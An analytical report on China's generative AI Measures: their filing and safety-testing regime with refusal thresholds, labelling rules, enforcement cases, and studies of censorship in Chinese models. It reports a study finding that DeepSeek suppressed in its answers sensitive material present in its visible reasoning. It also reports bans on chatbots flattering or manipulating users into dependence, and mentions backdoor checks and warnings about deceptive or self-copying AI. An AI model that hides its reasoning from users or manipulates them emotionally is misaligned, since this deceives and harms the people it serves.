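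The opinion is closer to Toner's position than the draft was. It tells judges to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users, and to consider whether a model is general or specialised, and open or closed. It also treats providers more like platforms than like authors, despite the word "producer" in Article 9. The opinion and Article 9 can coexist because the opinion mainly concerns compensation between private parties, while Article 9 sets providers' duties to the state, so a regulator can act against a chatbot's answer even if nobody has notified the company.

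### What users lost, and what other laws still require

| Subject | April draft | The Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Users must give their real identity | No mention |
| Profiling | Banned, subject to other laws | No mention |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities |
| Misuse | Suspend or end service for breaches of law, business ethics or social morality | Graded steps, from warnings to ending service, for illegal activity |
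| Over-reliance | Prevent it among all users | Prevent it among minors |

Dropping the draft's real-name clause changed little, because the clause only restated the Cybersecurity Law, which remains in force. The deep synthesis rules separately require providers to verify users' identities.

Users lost a real protection when the final rules dropped the draft's ban on profiling. The Personal Information Protection Law still requires a legal ground for profiling, such as consent, and restricts automated decisions about individuals. But a company can obtain consent through a screen that few people read, whereas the draft would have prohibited profiling unless another law allowed it. Article 11 partly compensates by barring providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and requiring them to handle people's requests to see, copy, correct or delete their information.

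User conversations are also valuable as training data. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* explains that a national standard lets companies train on them by default if users can opt out within four clicks. In December 2025 the CAC proposed that providers of human-like chatbots get users' separate consent before doing so. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, expected AI companies to oppose the proposal together.

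The final Measures keep the draft's retraining requirement in a weaker form, dropping only the three-month deadline. Sun and Zeng describe Article 14 as merely requiring providers to stop, remove and report illegal content, but it also requires corrective measures "such as model optimization training". O'Shaughnessy had read the deadline as a sign of leniency because it gave developers time to repair a fault. For engineers, the harder part was ensuring that the model would not produce the content again, because further training makes an answer less likely but a differently worded prompt may still produce it.

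A less noticed deletion weakened protection for people harmed by chatbots. The draft required a provider to stop generating content once it learned that the content violated someone's portrait rights, reputation, privacy or trade secrets. Article 15 of the final Measures only requires providers, in general terms, to run a complaints system, publish its procedures and time limits, and respond. Three years later, the Supreme People's Court's notice rule restored much of the lost protection, at least for personal rights.

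### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output under the deep synthesis rules. Those rules require a visible label only where content could confuse or mislead the public, so companies had to judge when one was needed. More detailed labelling measures took effect in September 2025, as Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) notes. These measures cover text as well as pictures and sound. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones, which sit in a file's metadata and identify the service that made it.

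The 2025 measures also apply to platforms where people share content. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded files for implicit labels and tell viewers when it finds one or detects other signs that AI produced the material. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider keeps a record. Because metadata is easy to remove, the system works better against people who carelessly leave AI content unlabelled than against those determined to pass it off as real.

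### Dependence on chatbots

When the agencies narrowed the duty to prevent over-reliance so that it covered only minors, they left adults without a specific safeguard. That safeguard returned for one kind of service on 10 April 2026, when the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like interactive AI. The measures took effect on 15 July. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes their target as services that simulate a personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures do not cover customer service, study aids or work assistants that do not do this.

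The measures prohibit excessive flattery that induces dependence or damages a user's real relationships, as well as emotional manipulation that leads to unreasonable decisions. Roeingh stresses that these bans, unlike the lists in Article 4, apply to a pattern of behaviour rather than to particular harmful sentences. Providers must remind every user who has chatted for more than two hours without a break, and must not obstruct anyone who tries to leave. If a user is in immediate danger of self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or other close virtual relationships, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any such service.

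Large companies reacted at once. Tencent closed the companion feature in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and Alibaba ended its own on 15 July. ByteDance withdrew the feature from Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, and gave them until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. The companies made these decisions themselves, and ByteDance moved its companions to another app, though Roeingh treats the closures as proof that China enforced the rules. Maoxiang's privacy policy states only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and a minor can get around an identity check with someone else's ID.

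## Filing, testing and enforcement since August 2023

The April draft would have required every generative AI product to undergo a CAC security assessment and enter the algorithm registry before it served the public. Article 17 of the Measures keeps both duties but limits them to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise people. Sun and Zeng call this a targeted approach because the rules no longer treat every service as one that might sway the public.

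The narrowing achieved little in practice, because the key phrase is so broad that it plainly covers a general chatbot. The phrase comes from CAC rules on online services, which cover forums, chat rooms, short video, livestreams, "information sharing", mini-programs and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to act. Wang and Yang of the law firm Guantao, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, advise companies to read the phrase widely, because any service that supplies information to the public may fall under it.

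### How filing became a condition for release

Article 17 does not mention permission to launch, and the registry rules it refers to give a company ten working days after launch to submit its entry. Taken alone, these provisions would require a company to notify the state about a service already running.

The CAC instead built a separate procedure for generative AI services, with its own review and its own number. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, treats this filing and the registry entry as two different things, although it cites Article 17 as the basis for the filing. A provider completes the filing in four steps:

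1. The provider tests its own service, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes an assessment report. Under the 2024 test document, three people sign a report that the provider prepares itself: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment, and the manager responsible for its legal part.
2. It applies through the cyberspace office of its province, which passes the application up to the CAC.
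3. The CAC reviews the application together with other departments.
4. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number in a list on its website.

Registration, which is lighter than filing, applies to a public application that directly calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise. The local office handles it without sending it to Beijing. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its app would register, whereas the developer of the chatbot's model would file. The rule covers direct calls, so a company that retrains the model first probably needs its own filing.

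Applications already online must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). App stores and local inspectors can easily spot a missing number.

### What the tests measure

In February 2024, six months after the Measures took effect, TC260 published the first detailed tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). On 25 April 2025, the Standardization Administration of China and the market regulator issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It has been in force since 1 November 2025.

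Neither document is law. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University stresses that the 2024 text is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. The GB/T prefix likewise marks a recommended standard. The tests gained force because, under TC260-003, providers are to submit the assessment report when they file.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern the core socialist values and repeat the banned content in Article 4 of the Measures. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

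A provider must check a data source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then tests the data and the model against these marks, which are the same in both documents:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
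| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of them |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 1,000 questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider compiles and updates monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The two refusal tests draw on separate banks of at least 500 questions each.

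The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The mark sets a numerical threshold for the "political alignment" that Triolo expected in 2023.

The limit on refusals stops a company from complying the easiest way, with a model that avoids politics altogether. The model has to give acceptable answers to questions on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. It should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content.

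If a company tests a new chatbot on the minimum samples, the model passes only if no more than 100 of 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, it refuses at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and it refuses no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. Suppose reviewers find a listed risk in 70 answers, so 93 percent pass, and the model refuses 290 of the questions it should refuse, or 97 percent. It still fails because it also refuses 24 of the questions it should answer, or 8 percent. The company retrains it to refuse less often. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, or 4 percent, but risky answers rise to 110, and the model now fails the main test at 89 percent.

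The tests, as written, have two weaknesses. Providers write their own questions, so they can make the test easier to pass by writing easy ones. There is also no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on separatism, a model could fail all 50 and still score about 97.5 percent. That score would pass under the standard, though a CAC reviewer would probably notice the failures.

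### What the 2025 standard changed

The question banks must now cover every medium a service produces and every language it supports. Training data must also be sampled separately for text, images, audio and video, so clean text can no longer offset bad images. Developers must regularly check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Models that run on a user's device need a built-in keyword check, safety logs and regular updates.

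Some requirements became looser. TC260 had required providers to act against a user, for example by suspending service, if the user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set and announce the number themselves. In 2024 TC260 also barred training on information that China's cybersecurity rules require networks to block, and told companies that build on someone else's base model to use one already filed. The requirements in the 2025 standard contain neither clause. Using foreign models is still not easy, however, because registration depends on calling a filed model.

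The 2024 document also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these risks. The new standard does not repeat the warning in its requirements or its list of 31 risks, so the numerical tests still mostly cover content.

Companies subject to the rules helped draft them, including Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business for both documents and DeepSeek for the second. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are enforceable, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

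### How many services have passed

By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed the process and received approval. Sun and Zeng caution that some may have filed voluntarily to reduce their legal risk. The CAC counted 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports a cumulative total of 988 by 30 June 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 in July and August. The CAC's November notice gives the latest total.

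| Date | Services filed, total | Applications registered, total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Local offices added 68 registrations in May and June 2026, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October, while the CAC completed 120 to 133 filings in each period. More companies are evidently building on models that have already passed. The totals do not show how many applicants the CAC rejected, how many gave up, or how long the successful ones waited.

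A filing can also change after approval. On 9 November 2026, Yicai reported that Apple had extended the filing for Apple Intelligence from phones to tablets and laptops.

### Inspections and penalties

Under Article 19, authorities may inspect a service after its launch. The provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical and data support. Sun and Zeng interpret this as a duty to hand over the actual data and algorithms, where the draft had required only descriptions. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) quotes the wording as "necessary support and assistance", which is less definite and leaves inspectors to decide what is necessary. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information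 confidential, which the draft did not require.

The draft set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one, and it allowed the authorities to end the service. Article 21 of the Measures contains neither penalty. In AGORA's text, the authorities first apply the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the violation, and they suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Sun and Zeng write that the article "merely provides for suspension of services", which omits the penalties under other laws.

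Those other laws have become harsher. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan. That is a hundred times the top fine in the draft Measures. The softening of the Measures in 2023 therefore protects a provider only when it breaches the Measures and no other law, as it might by training data labellers carelessly.

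### Enforcement in practice

Most of the known cases concern labels. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that in November 2025 cyberspace authorities summoned the operators of a batch of mobile apps that had failed to label AI-generated content. The authorities set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores or shut them down.

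On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products that recent inspections had found were not labelling AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel", according to Jiang (2026) in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Measures among the rules the products had broken, along with the Cybersecurity Law and the labelling rules. Neither report mentions a company fine or a suspension. For a company of ByteDance's size, being publicly named and having individual staff punished probably mattered more than a fine of 100,000 yuan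 would have.

A much larger campaign in 2026 targeted harmful AI-generated content, including misinformation, impersonation and material that endangers minors. The authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to an automated summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Posts and accounts belong mainly to users, so these figures are weak evidence of how well providers follow the Measures.

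No developer in these cases was punished for a model's answers to political questions. Models that give prohibited answers should fail testing before release, and the CAC publishes only the names of models that pass.

### Measuring censorship in the models

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate than those of the American models.

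In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared the model's visible reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or reworded in the answer, especially material on government accountability and civic mobilisation. Counting refusals would miss this. The tests also reward this kind of behaviour, since they penalise both risky answers and needless refusals.

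Neither study can isolate the effect of the Measures. Chinese models learn partly from a web that the state has censored for decades, and older rules already banned most of the same content. Pan and Xu asked their questions in both Chinese and English, which lets them partly separate the effect of training text from the effect of developers' choices. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between the two languages, which suggests deliberate tuning. But developers might have tuned their models similarly under the older rules. Isolating the effect of the filing tests would require comparable models from before and after August 2023, and few Chinese chatbots were public before then.

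### Did the tests hold the industry back?

Sheehan (2026) concedes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that, because of the tests, some companies waited several months for regulators to let them launch, and others moved from generative AI to industrial applications after looking at the requirements. China still largely caught up with the United States over the same period, under what he calls the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations".

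He does not credit the rules for this, and says talent, capital and computing power matter far more. He adds that American companies have regained some of their lead over the past year because they have more capital and computing power. He does credit the way China regulated. It issued narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards that companies helped to shape, and gave officials years of practice in reviewing models. He argues that this practice made enforcement faster and more reasonable.

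President Trump took the opposite view in May 2026, when he cancelled the signing of an order on government testing of AI models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. He was making a prediction about American companies and offered no evidence from China's experience.

A better objection comes from an earlier paper that Sheehan himself wrote with Singer for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They treat the softened Measures as part of a loosening that lasted until early 2025, and say that even the test standards, though burdensome, made it clearer to developers how to comply. If they are right, Chinese companies caught up while regulation was becoming lighter than the CAC had planned, so their success cannot show that the draft would have been harmless. It is also impossible to observe what the companies that left the field would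 have built.

The timing of the tests also limits what China's experience can prove. They are required when a service opens to the public, and the exemption for non-public research lets a laboratory train and improve a model for as long as it likes before applying. A delay of several months in gaining users and revenue can ruin a start-up, but it slows research much less at a company as rich as Alibaba. The delay also did not keep the public away for long. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).
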